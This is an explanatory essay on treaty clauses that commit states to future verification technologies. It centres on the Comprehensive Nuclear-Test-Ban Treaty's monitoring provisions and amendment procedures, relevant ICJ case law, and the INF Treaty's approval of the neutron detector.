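# Treaty clauses that commit parties to adopt future verification technologies

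## How a treaty can bind its parties to tools that do not exist yet

Many treaties that limit what states may do also contain rules for verification, the means by which parties check that the others are complying. Verification can rely on inspectors, seismometers, satellite photographs or compulsory reports. Governments sometimes agree on a limit before the tools for checking it exist, or before they trust the existing ones. They can delay signing, or they can sign a treaty that includes a way to adopt better tools later.

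The mildest way to bind parties to future tools is a technology-review clause, which obliges the parties or a treaty body to consider new verification methods. Stronger provisions oblige each party to accept a new tool once a named body approves it, or from a set date. A treaty on artificial intelligence would also face the problem of binding parties to future tools, because many tools for checking how a state uses its AI chips are still in development.

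### Why states sign before the checks are complete

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits all nuclear explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted it on 10 September 1996, and it opened for signature two weeks later, when states still had to build much of its worldwide monitoring network. Article IV also requires the parties to examine further monitoring methods. The preamble includes one reason for not waiting until the technology was ready. The parties were convinced that "the present international situation provides an opportunity" for disarmament measures (CTBTO, *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, 2022), and such an opportunity can pass before engineers finish their work.

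A network of stations also needs host countries, a budget and staff, and few governments will supply these for a treaty that nobody has signed. In November 1996 the signatories set up a Preparatory Commission and gave it a list of verification tasks. The drafters had allowed time for this work. Under Article XIV, which the UN's *Treaty Handbook* reproduces, the treaty could not enter into force until at least two years after it opened for signature.

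In other cases, the parties agree to a treaty before they have worked out how to judge one another's compliance. Article 8 of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that controls substances that damage the ozone layer, obliged the parties to "consider and approve procedures" for determining non-compliance. They did not adopt a detailed procedure until 1992, at a meeting in Copenhagen.

A state that signs before the verification tools exist makes concessions immediately in return for checks that may come late or never, and a partner who is comfortable with weak checks has little reason to hurry. The value of the promise of later checks depends on where it appears in the treaty and which verbs it uses.

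### The parts of a treaty

A treaty, in the general sense used in the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, is a written agreement that states or international organisations conclude under international law to create legal rights and duties. Its title makes no legal difference. Signing a treaty does not usually commit a state to its terms. If signature is subject to ratification, the state must only avoid defeating the treaty's purpose in the meantime. It consents to be bound later, when it ratifies, which gives its parliament time to approve the text and pass any necessary laws. The treaty enters into force on the conditions its drafters chose, often after a set number of ratifications.

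The word "protocol" covers several kinds of document. Some protocols come years after a "framework" treaty and add specific duties to it, as the Montreal Protocol did to a 1985 convention on the ozone layer. The test-ban treaty's Protocol came with the treaty and sets out how monitoring and inspections work. An annex is an attachment, usually a list or a technical table. One annex to the test-ban Protocol lists the stations that listen for seismic waves, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, or sample the air for radioactive particles. Operational manuals contain the most detail. Under the *Protocol to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*, the monitoring system must meet the "technical and operational requirements specified in the relevant operational manuals", so a state that ratifies the treaty accepts a duty whose technical details are in a separate document.

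An amendment is a formal change to a treaty's provisions. The *Treaty Handbook* describes the usual procedure: a party proposes a change, the treaty's secretariat circulates it, a conference or executive body adopts it, and each party then decides whether to ratify it. Under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change, an amendment takes effect ninety days after three-quarters of the parties have accepted it, and only for those that have. When a treaty requires acceptance by a proportion of the parties, the number needed can change, because the UN Secretary-General's practice is to count every state that is a party at the time, including those that joined after the amendment was adopted. Some treaties have a quicker procedure, in which a change takes effect if no party objects within a set period.

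If adding a new sensor requires a full amendment, the change may therefore take years and may bind only some parties. Drafters who expect the technology to change have good reason to put the technical detail in an annex or manual that is easier to amend.

### Duties to try and duties to succeed

An obligation of conduct requires a state to make an effort, such as to cooperate or negotiate, but not to achieve a particular outcome. An obligation of result requires it to achieve a stated outcome, such as having a monitor in place by a given date. A state that tries honestly and fails has met an obligation of conduct but breached an obligation of result. Drafters who do not know whether a tool will ever work therefore have reason to impose only an obligation of conduct.

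*Railway Traffic between Lithuania and Poland* (1931), an advisory opinion that the Permanent Court of International Justice gave the League of Nations, is an early authority on how far such a promise binds. The First World War had destroyed a stretch of the railway from Vilna to the port of Libau. Local repairs did not last, and after a Polish general occupied Vilna in 1920 the stretch stayed out of use for more than ten years. In December 1927 the League's Council recommended that the two governments begin direct negotiations to establish good relations, and both accepted. Their talks at Königsberg in 1928 produced no agreement on the railway. Lithuania later told the court that it would keep its part of the line shut until an arbitrator or a court had settled who should have Vilna.

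Poland argued that Lithuania, by accepting the Council's recommendation, had undertaken to reach an agreement as well as to negotiate, and so had to reopen the line. The judges agreed in part, holding that the two governments had to enter into negotiations and pursue them as far as possible, with a view to concluding agreements. But "an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach an agreement", and Lithuania in particular did not have to conclude the "administrative and technical agreements" without which no traffic could resume. A new verification tool depends on agreements of this sort, about where the device goes, who services it and who sees the data.

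Poland's second argument relied on the League's Covenant, in which members had promised to secure freedom of communications and transit. The court answered that this general promise did not oblige a state to open any particular line, and that specific duties had to come from other conventions. By the same reasoning, a general duty to make verification effective would probably not oblige a party to accept a particular sensor.

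In *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean (Bolivia v. Chile)* (2018), the International Court of Justice, the UN successor to the League of Nations' court, had to decide whether a duty to negotiate existed at all. Bolivia had lost its coast to Chile in a nineteenth-century war, and a 1904 peace treaty confirmed the loss. Bolivia claimed that Chilean statements and joint documents going back to 1920 had nonetheless obliged Chile to negotiate Bolivia's sovereign access to the sea.

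The judges said that a duty to negotiate requires each side to pay reasonable regard to the other's interests and to hold meaningful talks, which they are not when a state "insists upon its own position without contemplating any modification". They found no such duty between Bolivia and Chile, because neither the wording nor the circumstances showed that the two states had meant to commit themselves legally. In a 1950 note Chile said it was "willing" to negotiate, in Bolivia's translation, or "open" to it, in Chile's, and the Court found no obligation in either version. In 1975 the two presidents undertook to continue a dialogue "in order to search for formulas" for problems such as Bolivia's lack of a coast, but the Court treated that declaration as political. A 2006 agenda listed "the maritime issue", but listing a topic created no duty to negotiate it. The documents also did not create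 a duty when taken together.

A clause in a ratified treaty has a much stronger claim to be binding than these notes and communiqués, because ratification already shows an intention to make a legal commitment. What the parties must do still depends on the wording. A clause saying they "shall negotiate" procedures for a new tool obliges them to hold genuine talks, while one saying they "have expressed their readiness to consider" a new tool may not oblige them to do anything.

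States can also promise to achieve a result, not only to hold talks. The International Court of Justice gave the example of Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, on negotiations towards nuclear disarmament, which it had earlier read as an "obligation to achieve a precise result". But Article VI has no deadline, so failure to disarm does not become a breach on any particular day. A promised result is much easier to enforce when the treaty ties it to a date or a defined event.

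### General words and later inventions

General wording can sometimes let a treaty cover a later invention without renegotiation. The International Court of Justice case *Navigational and Related Rights* (2009) concerned an 1858 treaty that gave Costa Rica a perpetual right to navigate part of the San Juan river, which is under Nicaragua's sovereignty, "con objetos de comercio". The judges took the phrase to mean "for the purposes of commerce". Nicaragua argued that "commerce" had to keep its 1858 meaning of trade in goods, which would have excluded boats carrying tourists. Costa Rica wanted a broader reading that included contact between riverside villages and journeys by officials providing health care and schooling.

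The Court accepted neither reading. It presumes that the parties meant a term to evolve if the term is generic, they knew its meaning was likely to change, and the treaty runs for a very long time or has no end date. A court that applies the current meaning is then following the parties' original intention. "Comercio" names a class of activity and the 1858 treaty was permanent, so the present meaning governed and Costa Rica could carry tourists for a fare. Costa Rica could not treat every voyage as commerce, because then the phrase would have limited almost nothing.

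The presumption does not cover every old word. The Court pointed to earlier cases in which it had kept the original meaning, including one about "the centre of the main channel" of a river in an 1890 treaty. *Case Concerning the Dispute Regarding Navigational and Related Rights* (2011), a case note on the judgment, describes evolving interpretation as a technique associated mainly with human rights treaties and, until then, less evident elsewhere in international law. Opinio Juris' *Milanovic on the ICJ's Method of Treaty Interpretation* (2009) relays the lawyer Marko Milanovic's criticism that the Court's method was confused.

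Whether a verification right extends to future technology depends mostly on how general its wording is. Under a permanent treaty, a right to use "monitoring equipment" would plausibly cover a new kind of sensor invented thirty years later, but a right to use "seismometers" would not. The presumption that general terms cover later inventions applies less well to a treaty that expires after ten years. Even a broad reading does not settle whether the new sensor works or where it should go, and a party that dislikes the device can dispute the reading for years.

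A more reliable method is for states to ratify the duty now and let a named body supply its content later. In its 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice confirmed that decisions by a conference of the parties can create binding obligations when the treaty so provides. Its example was the Paris Agreement, which requires parties to supply certain information about their climate plans in accordance with "any relevant decisions" of the parties' meeting, including decisions made after states ratified. Without such a provision, a conference decision may still count as an agreement on how to interpret the treaty if it expresses real agreement among the parties.

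### Six questions about any clause

When a treaty leaves some of its terms to a later decision, a party's obligations depend on how that decision is made. Six questions are enough to identify those obligations.

1. What do the parties promise: an effort, or an outcome?
2. Who judges that a tool is ready? It may be each party for itself, a conference of all of them, or a technical body, meaning a commission, working group or secretariat that tests equipment and advises on or settles verification procedures.
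3. By what test? Validation is a finding, by a stated test, that a tool detects what it should, resists tampering and does not reveal protected secrets. If the treaty contains no test, a reluctant party can always ask for another trial.
4. By what vote? Consensus gives every party a veto.
5. What happens if nobody acts?
6. What rule applies in the meantime?

An invented example shows how much turns on the answers. Suppose a treaty caps the number of nuclear warheads each party may store. Inspectors can count sealed containers, but no party will let them look inside. A monitor that showed whether a container held a warhead, without revealing the warhead's design, would close the gap, and no such monitor has yet satisfied all the parties. A weak clause might read:

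> The Parties shall cooperate in examining new technologies for confirming the contents of containers, and shall consider their use under this Treaty where appropriate.

A strong one might read:

> The Technical Commission shall test every container monitor that a Party submits. It shall approve, by a two-thirds vote, any monitor that correctly identifies at least 98 of 100 test containers, withstands the tampering trials in Annex C and records no design information. Each Party shall install an approved monitor at every declared storage site within 180 days of approval. Until then each Party shall admit four inspections a year at each site, rising to twelve from 1 January 2033 if the Commission has approved no monitor by that date.

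| Question | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| What do the parties promise? | To cooperate and to consider | To install an approved monitor within 180 days |
| Who judges that a tool is ready? | In effect, each party | The Technical Commission |
| By what test? | "Where appropriate" | 98 of 100 containers, tampering trials, no design information |
| By what vote? | None given, so in practice everyone must agree | Two-thirds |
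| What if nobody acts? | Nothing changes | Twelve inspections a year from 2033 |
| What applies meanwhile? | Whatever the rest of the treaty allows | Four inspections a year at each site |

Suppose a laboratory produces a working monitor in 2030, and one party, call it B, does not want it. Under the weak clause, B has to take part in the examination and seriously consider the results. If it then concludes that the monitor is not appropriate, it has still kept its promise. The other parties would have a legal complaint only if B refused to engage, or took part with its mind already made up, and that is hard to prove.

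Under the strong clause, B can argue and vote in the Commission. If it loses the vote, it has 180 days to install the monitors, after which good faith does not excuse a failure to install them. The clause combines an approval trigger, which starts an obligation only when a named body approves a tool, with a dated start, which starts an obligation on a set date unless the parties decide otherwise.

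The strong clause is also much harder to obtain. B has to agree, before the monitor exists, that other states may outvote it on equipment inside its own weapons stores. It might well insist that the Commission decide by consensus, which would let it block every monitor submitted. But the extra inspections would still begin in 2033, so if B blocked the monitors, it would have to accept eight more visits a year at every site.

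## The test-ban treaty's duty to examine new monitoring methods

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty contains a weak clause much like the one about container monitors, and elsewhere makes a firmer promise about one kind of detector. Both concern the International Monitoring System, the treaty's worldwide network of sensors. The Protocol provides for 321 stations: 170 that record seismic waves, 80 that sample the air for radioactive material, 60 that detect infrasound (sound too low to hear) and 11 that detect underwater explosions. Their data goes to a centre in Vienna, which must give every party access to all of it.

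### What Article IV(11) requires

Under Article IV(11) of the treaty, each party "undertakes to cooperate" in improving verification and in examining additional technologies "such as electromagnetic pulse monitoring or satellite monitoring". The examination is meant to produce, "when appropriate", specific measures that make verification more efficient and cost-effective. An electromagnetic pulse is a burst of radio waves from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which antennas on the ground can detect from far away.

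This is an obligation of conduct, so a party that studied satellites and concluded that they cost too much would have met it. Under the next sentence, measures "shall, when agreed, be incorporated" in the treaty, its Protocol or the operational manuals. That duty begins only once the parties have agreed, and nothing obliges them to agree. The paragraph also sets no deadline, no test for whether a technology is good enough and no budget for assessing one.

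Under Article II, the Conference of the States Parties, where each party has one vote, "shall consider and review" scientific developments that could affect the treaty. It may have the Director-General set up a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, and the Director-General may also form temporary groups of scientists to examine particular questions. The Conference tries to decide matters of substance by consensus, but if it has not reached consensus after a 24-hour delay, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. One reluctant state therefore could not stop the others from ordering a study of satellite monitoring, though it could stop them from adding satellites to the system afterwards.

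### Adding a new kind of sensor

Under Article IV(23), adding or deleting a monitoring technology requires the full amendment procedure in Article VII. If the treaty were in force, a party's proposal to add satellites to the monitoring system would have to go through this procedure.

1. The Director-General circulates the proposal. Unless at least 91 parties reply within 30 days that they support considering it further, it goes no further.
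2. An Amendment Conference meets, at least 60 days after the circulation and normally straight after the regular annual session.
3. The amendment needs the votes of a majority of all the parties, so 91 again, and no votes against.
4. Every state that voted for it must then ratify it. Thirty days after the last of them does so, the amendment takes effect for all 180 parties.

Suppose 120 states vote for the satellite amendment and 60 abstain. The amendment passes, but it takes effect only once all 120 have ratified it. It then binds the 60 abstainers too, without their ratification. A government that likes the satellites but doubts that its parliament would approve them might therefore help more by abstaining than by voting yes. A single vote against, for any reason, would have defeated the amendment at the conference.

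The same veto protects the sensors already in the system, since removing a technology takes the same route as adding one.

The adopted treaty text does not allow the Executive Council, a body of 51 elected parties, to add satellites or pulse sensors by consensus without an Amendment Conference. The Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), an early account of the negotiations, incorrectly states that the Council could do so. According to the US government's article-by-article analysis, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, new technologies must go through the full amendment procedure, including ratification by every state that voted yes.

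### Adding a station or a better instrument

Adding stations of an existing kind is much easier. Article IV(24) classes changes to the number of stations, and to details such as their location, as "administrative or technical", so they qualify for a simplified procedure that does not require each party to ratify an amendment.

Suppose an island state offers to host a 61st infrasound station and submits the proposal on 1 January. The Director-General has 60 days, until early March, to publish a technical evaluation, a cost estimate and a report on whether the states directly affected agree. The Executive Council has 90 days from receiving the proposal, until about 1 April, to make a recommendation, which requires the votes of two-thirds of all its members, or 34. Under a silence procedure, the parties then have 90 days to object, and if none does, the change is approved at the end of June.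 Changes normally take effect 180 days after the Director-General announces their approval, but for changes to the monitoring system the Council is, "as a rule", to recommend that they take effect at once.

If a party objects, the proposal goes to the next session of the Conference, where two-thirds of those voting can adopt it. A single party can therefore delay the new station by some months but cannot veto it.

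However, a state "directly affected" can veto it, and Article IV does not define that phrase. The host state plainly qualifies, and a neighbour might claim that it does too. In January 1996 Russia asked for extra stations near the nuclear powers' test sites, and China objected strongly to closer monitoring of its site at Lop Nor. The negotiators settled the dispute partly by moving a planned station in Kazakhstan nearer to the Chinese border, which did not need China's explicit agreement. If someone proposed a similar move once the treaty was in force, China could argue that it was directly affected.

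Installing a better instrument at an existing station requires even less procedure. Technical standards are in the operational manuals, which the treaty's Technical Secretariat can change with the Executive Council's approval. The parties receive notice of the change but have no period in which to object. If the Secretariat proposed to halve the smallest amount of radioactive xenon that certain stations must be able to detect, 34 votes in the Council would be enough for the new standard to apply. The Protocol's paragraph on station maintenance also provides that a state hosting a station "shall agree to make the necessary changes in the equipment" to meet agreed requirements. Under Article IV, the organisation pays for upgrades to most kinds of station. A host could dispute whether a standard it had opposed was an "agreed" one. Even so, the Protocol's provision commits states to better tools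 much more strongly than Article IV(11) does.

States can also offer data from their own stations. Under Article IV(27) and (28), the Secretariat may certify a national station, at that state's expense, as a "cooperating national facility". The data centre uses the station's data only when a party asks, to help clarify a suspicious event or support a request for an inspection. The station must meet the standards for a facility in the monitoring system, which suggests that the arrangement was meant for more sensors of the four kinds already in that system. The Acronym Institute thought it unclear whether satellite data could also be submitted this way.

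New rules for on-site inspections need a full amendment, because Article VII(7) allows the simplified procedure only for changes to the Protocol's annexes and its parts on monitoring and confidence-building.

### Why the drafters named satellites and left them out

The debate that led to Article IV(11) began soon after negotiations opened in Geneva in January 1994. Wolfgang Hoffmann, the German ambassador who first chaired the working group on verification, asked delegations whether the treaty should provide a mechanism and resources for developing further monitoring techniques after signature. He called this the "evolutionary approach". Russia supported it, wanting the system to start from a practical baseline and add new methods gradually, and many non-aligned states came to agree. *Unfinished Business*, Rebecca Johnson's history of the negotiations for UNIDIR, recounts that France, Britain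 and the United States objected at once because they saw it as open-ended verification. (Johnson also wrote the Acronym Institute's report, so the two accounts do not corroborate each other.) The objection had some force, because a government that accepts an evolving system cannot tell its parliament what equipment the country will host or what it will cost.

China wanted satellites and electromagnetic pulse sensors in the system from the start. During the first year the working group compared seven technologies: the four that ended up in the treaty, ground-based optical sensors, ground-based pulse sensors and satellites. The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on a Nuclear Test Ban* (1995) lists a Chinese paper of 30 November 1994 on a global satellite monitoring system and another of 20 February 1995 on a global electromagnetic pulse system. China argued that both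 were essential for detecting explosions at high altitude or in space, and that about 60 pulse sensors would cost relatively little. It thought the two systems would make the infrasound network unnecessary. Only Pakistan supported China on satellites.

Most other delegations thought a satellite network built only for this treaty would cost far too much. The treaty's organisation could get what it needed from national and commercial satellites. Pulse sensors attracted wider interest, but lightning also gives off pulses, and experts expected a high rate of false alarms. China proposed software to tell lightning from a nuclear explosion, but other experts doubted it would work.

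China also had a political reason to insist. The United States and others planned to use their own intelligence satellites and sensors, known as national technical means, to check compliance and justify requests for inspections. The US delegation called the right to use national means a "treaty breaker". China and Pakistan opposed their use because only a few states had such equipment and those states could choose what to show. Because China rejected national satellites but accepted that satellite information was useful, it had "little option but to argue for satellites to be part of" the shared system, according to the Acronym Institute.

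By the end of 1995 the draft ran to 97 pages, with more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording. Delegations had still largely agreed on the monitoring system, including the locations of many stations, according to the Acronym Institute. Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the final year, left satellites and pulse sensors out of the system but named both in the clause on future improvements. His text also let states use information from national technical means if they obtained it in line with international law, including respect for sovereignty. China accepted this, and China and Pakistan dropped their objections to infrasound. China was evidently unwilling to hold up the treaty over satellites. In the last stage it held out on two other matters, the procedure for inspections and the list of states that had to join before entry into force, according to *China and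 the CTBT Negotiations*, from Stanford's CISAC.

China got nearly the reverse of what it had asked for. Satellite data can support a request for an inspection, but they come from the states that own satellites, on terms those states set. The parties have no shared satellite network. China has the right to raise the subject again, but any party can veto the result.

### The firmer promise on noble gases

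The treaty deals differently with noble gases. These gases hardly react with anything, so radioactive xenon from an underground explosion can seep up through cracks in the rock that trap solid particles. Detecting it is strong evidence that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves alone cannot show.

All 80 radionuclide stations, which sample the air for radioactive material, must be able to detect particles. Under paragraph 10 of Part I of the Protocol, 40 of them "shall also be capable" of detecting noble gases when the treaty enters into force. The Conference chooses which 40 at its initial session, on the recommendation of the Preparatory Commission. At its first regular annual session, the Conference must "consider and decide on a plan" for extending noble-gas monitoring throughout the network. The Director-General must prepare a report on how to do this.

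The treaty imposes an obligation of result for the first 40 detectors, tied to a defined event. For the rest of the network, it imposes a weaker duty to decide on a plan. But that duty specifies the technology, the decision-maker and the meeting at which the item must come up, while Article IV(11) specifies none of these. The wording also implies that the Conference will decide how, not whether, to extend the coverage. Two-thirds of those voting can adopt the plan, so a few determined opponents could not block it. However, the paragraph sets no date for finishing the remaining 40 stations and has no provision for what happens if the Conference fails to decide.

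| Change | Who decides | Can one party block it? |
|---|---|---|
| A new technology, such as satellites | An Amendment Conference, then ratification by every state that voted yes | Yes, by voting no |
| An extra station of an existing kind | The Executive Council recommends it; if a party objects, the Conference decides by two-thirds | Only if it is "directly affected" |
| A stricter standard for existing instruments | The Secretariat, with 34 of the Council's 51 votes | No |
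| Noble-gas detection at the other 40 radionuclide stations | The Conference, by two-thirds if it cannot reach consensus | No |

Noble-gas detectors got better terms because every delegation in the expert group on radionuclides except China's favoured including them. The majority expected them to help identify an explosion within about ten days, and to help catch a state that muffled its test by setting it off inside a large cavern. China's experts argued that the detectors would add a good deal to the cost, that their effectiveness was hard to judge, and that they would help with underground tests only if they were very close by. China proposed that the parties add the detectors later if further study justified them, but it accepted 40 in the final round of concessions.

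Delegations had opposite reasons for wanting a promise to review new methods later. Russia had supported the idea because it would allow new methods to be added, while China used it to keep one out. A technology-review clause can win wide support because it appeals to both sides, so that support is a poor measure of how many states want the technology.

### The ten-year review

Article VIII provides for a conference ten years after entry into force to review how the treaty is working, unless a majority of parties decides otherwise. The review "shall take into account any new scientific and technological developments". The Conference may call later reviews at ten-year intervals by a simple majority of those voting, or sooner by the procedure for matters of substance.

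A review conference could examine satellite monitoring and recommend it, but the recommendation alone would change nothing. A party would still have to propose an amendment, which any other party could block.

Article VIII has a far more detailed procedure for the "peaceful" nuclear explosions that China wanted to keep available for mining and engineering. If any party asks, the review conference must consider whether to permit them. If it decides by consensus to do so, it must start work "without delay" on an amendment. Canada had suggested the paragraph to help China accept a treaty that prohibits such explosions. This kind of amendment is harder to pass than an ordinary one, because it needs consensus at the review conference as well as the usual unopposed vote at an Amendment Conference. The treaty has no similar procedure for new monitoring technologies, so a party that wanted pulse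 sensors would have to argue for them under the general words about scientific developments.

### Thirty years of waiting

None of these procedures has ever operated, because the treaty is not in force. Article XIV first requires ratification by 44 named states, all of which had nuclear power or research reactors in the mid-1990s. On 7 July 2026 Tonga became the 179th state to ratify, according to CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026), but it is not one of the 44. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified; India, North Korea and Pakistan have not signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

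The treaty is under political and financial strain. In late 2025 the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and President Trump accused Russia and China of having carried out tests, which they deny (Lederer, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, 2026). Funding problems also threaten the monitoring work (The Brussels Times, *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections*, 2026).

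Article VII allows amendments and simplified changes only after the treaty enters into force, so the delay prevents the parties from adding satellites or formally adding a 61st infrasound station. The deadline for 40 noble-gas detectors and the meeting that must decide on the rest are also still to come. If all nine missing states had ratified by 1 January 2027, the treaty would enter into force on 30 June 2027, and the Conference would have to meet by the end of July. The decision on the noble-gas plan would probably come in 2028 and the first review in 2037.

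The Preparatory Commission has already built most of the verification system, before the treaty has entered into force. Its mandate is to make "all necessary preparations" for verification to work from the day the treaty does so. The treaty does not define how much of the system must work by that day. The US government's interpretation, available on the FAS website, is that not every station needs to be operating.

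When the treaty opened for signature, noble-gas detection was the least mature part of the system, because no state had an automatic xenon detector proven in routine service worldwide. From 1999, laboratories in France, Russia, Sweden and the United States worked with the Commission to develop and compare four designs in the International Noble Gas Experiment, which included side-by-side trials in Freiburg, Germany. By about 2020, the Commission had installed roughly 30 of the 40 systems due at entry into force and certified about 25 as meeting its requirements. Fewer than a third of the network's 80 stations had a certified system.

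North Korea's nuclear tests gave some evidence on China's old objection. About two weeks after the first test, in October 2006, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected extra xenon-133, and wind models traced it to a release in North Korea. The station had contributed something from thousands of kilometres away. But the network found no xenon from the 2009 test, and after the February 2013 test, a station at Takasaki in Japan detected xenon only after about 55 days. How much gas escapes depends heavily on the rock and on how well the tester sealed the shaft. Factories that make medical isotopes also release radioactive xenon, so analysts have to rule them out each time.

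Most of the first detectors collected one air sample every 12 or 24 hours. Newer ones, such as Sweden's SAUNA III, France's SPALAX NG and the American Xenon International, take a sample every six to eight hours and can detect smaller amounts of gas. Shorter sampling periods help analysts work out when a plume arrived, and so where it came from. These detectors do not count as a new technology under Article IV(23), because they measure gases that the Protocol already lists, at stations it already provides for.

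A separate clause in the Protocol covers the analysis software, requiring that the International Data Centre in Vienna "shall progressively enhance its technical capabilities" as it gains experience. The centre's analysts have used a program called NET-VISA alongside the older software to work out which signals from different stations belong to the same event. It weighs how probable each combination of signals is. Such software can find small explosions that the existing sensors recorded but the older software missed.

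The Commission also brings in outside scientists. It held meetings in 2006 and 2009, and since 2011 it has held a science and technology conference in Vienna every two years, where researchers present new sensors and ways of analysing the data. These meetings come closest to the joint examination that Article IV(11) describes, but they are voluntary and their participants cannot adopt new methods. The Group of Scientific Experts, which prepared the seismic network before the treaty existed, could not adopt methods either.

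Preparations for inspections also continue, although nobody can request an inspection yet. In November 2026, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in an inspection exercise in Namibia, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the Commission's head, Robert Floyd. The inspection rules cannot yet be applied to an allegation of testing, but the data centre's records already help states check one, according to CAPSS (2026), an Indian defence research centre. The monitoring improvements are therefore already useful in practice.

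### Did the upgrades come through the clause?

Almost all of the additions to the test-ban treaty's monitoring system were made without using Article IV(11), the duty to examine new monitoring methods. The noble-gas detectors are in the system because the Protocol names them and sets their number. A preparatory body with a budget and technical staff introduced the better xenon detectors and the new software, which fit within technologies the negotiators had already agreed on. The two methods that Article IV(11) names, satellites and electromagnetic pulse sensors, are still outside the system thirty years later.

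This is weaker evidence against the clause than it looks. The treaty is not in force, so Article IV(11) has never bound anyone and has not failed in the ordinary sense, and no technology could have been added by amendment. The original objections may also have been right. States can now buy good satellite images from private companies, which weakens the case for paying for a dedicated network, and lightning is still a problem for pulse sensors. A binding duty to examine the two methods might have led to a careful study that reached the same answer.

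The noble-gas record is more informative because it involves a technology that most states wanted but that did not fully work in 1996. Although the legal deadline has never started to run, the Commission installed most of the first 40 detectors. It had a target number and sites to choose from, and nobody had to win a new vote on including noble gases in the system. For the other 40 stations, the Protocol provides only for a later decision, and work has largely waited for the Conference that is supposed to make it.

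## Technical bodies that test and admit new equipment

Other arms control treaties, like the test-ban treaty, rely on technical bodies to admit new equipment. Most of these bodies are commissions of government delegates with expert working groups, and they differ a good deal in what they can approve without government ratification.

### From proposal to routine use

A new instrument usually goes through five steps. A party or a secretariat proposes it, experts from several parties test it together, and the parties agree how inspectors will use it. Someone then checks each unit before it enters service. Finally, the parties need a way to settle disputes about a device or its readings.

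The arrangements for an American neutron detector under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty show these steps in detail. The 1987 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including the Soviet SS-20. The Soviet Union could keep the SS-25, which had a longer range but was carried in a similar canister. An SS-20 had three warheads and an SS-25 had one, so a detector could tell them apart by their neutron patterns without anyone opening the canister.

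The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions* (available on the Federation of American Scientists' website), agreed in December 1989, set out how Soviet officials would examine and approve American detectors. The Americans were to bring three detectors to the Soviet Union. Soviet officials would choose one to buy, and after 30 days they had to say whether the Americans could use that model. They could also partly dismantle the other two while the Americans watched, as long as they did no damage. Because Soviet officials chose which detector to keep, the Americans could not hide spying equipment in any of them without risking discovery.

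For the joint test, the Soviet side would present nine canisters of each missile type, and the Americans would pick two of each. Soviet staff would take readings at dozens of points around each canister, then open one of each type to confirm its contents. The SS-25 readings became the benchmark. On a later inspection, a canister passed if every reading was within 50 per cent of the benchmark for that point. If any reading fell outside that range, the hosts had to open the canister. Even if every canister passed, the inspectors chose one to be opened.

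Between inspections, the detectors stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could enter alone. The memorandum also covered disputes about other equipment that inspectors brought into the country. If the Soviet escort still doubted that an item was suitable after hearing the American explanation, the inspectors had to do without it, and both team leaders sent their written views to their governments. The host therefore prevailed in every such dispute until someone more senior settled it.

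### Twenty years of seismic trials

The Group of Scientific Experts prepared the test-ban treaty's seismic network. The Conference on Disarmament's predecessor in Geneva decided to create the group on 22 July 1976, according to a progress report to the Conference on Disarmament (1991). Governments chose the experts, who adopted their reports by consensus. The experts were to design and test a system for exchanging seismic data, but not to judge whether it would be good enough to verify a test ban, so governments that disagreed about a ban could still send their seismologists.

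The group's first worldwide trial took place in 1984. According to the group's report to the Conference on Disarmament, stations measured basic features of each signal, such as arrival time and strength, and sent the figures over the network that weather services use to exchange data. This put little strain on the communications of the time, but an analyst in another country had to trust the station's figures, because measuring the signal again required a full recording of the ground's movement.

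In August 1986 the Soviet Union proposed exchanging full recordings, and in 1987 the group agreed to a second trial in which participants would exchange them. The trial's main phase ran in 1991. By then, experts from 32 countries had presented national research to the group, according to a list the group gave the Conference on Disarmament.

The third trial began full-scale operation on 1 January 1995, a year into the test-ban negotiations. *GSETT 3* (1994), an article from the planning stage, called it an "operationally realistic test" of rapid data collection. A centre near Washington received data continuously from a core set of stations and requested data from others as needed. The test-ban treaty uses the same arrangement for its 170 seismic stations, of which 50 send data continuously and 120 supply it on request.

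The negotiators' mandate, which the Acronym Institute reproduces, required them to take the group's work into account. In March 1994 the group also gave them a 28-page report on seismic monitoring and the third trial. Ringdal (1996) gave the group much of the credit for making seismic monitoring the most developed of the treaty's four technologies. Frode Ringdal was the group's scientific secretary, so he was hardly neutral, and seismologists had also been running earthquake networks for decades. But the negotiators did adopt a network design that had already worked on a large scale, and they had no comparable trial of noble-gas detectors.

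The group could not oblige any government to supply data or adopt a method. Its work became part of a treaty only because governments decided after the Cold War that they wanted a test ban. Contributing research also did not commit a state to the treaty. Of the nine states that must still ratify the test-ban treaty before it can enter into force, seven were among the 32 that had contributed research (counting Russia as the Soviet Union's successor).

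### The X-ray scanner at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty had a more powerful body, the Special Verification Commission. Under Article XIII, quoted in Arms Control Law's *The U.S.-Russian INF Treaty Dispute* (2016), either side could call a meeting to resolve compliance questions or to agree measures to improve the treaty's "viability and effectiveness". The commission had only two members, and both had to agree to any decision. Measures they agreed needed no further ratification. The treaty's inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, provides that such measures are not amendments, and the 1989 memorandum took effect the day the two sides signed it.

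The protocol gave the parties 30 days from the treaty's entry into force to agree on the characteristics of inspection equipment and how to use it. The treaty entered into force on 1 June 1988, so the deadline was 1 July. The parties did not sign the memorandum until 21 December 1989, almost 18 months late.

Inspections went ahead anyway because the commission had agreed at its first session to apply draft procedures provisionally. Inspectors carried out more than 200 that summer and autumn, according to a US On-Site Inspection Agency history on the Federation of American Scientists website.

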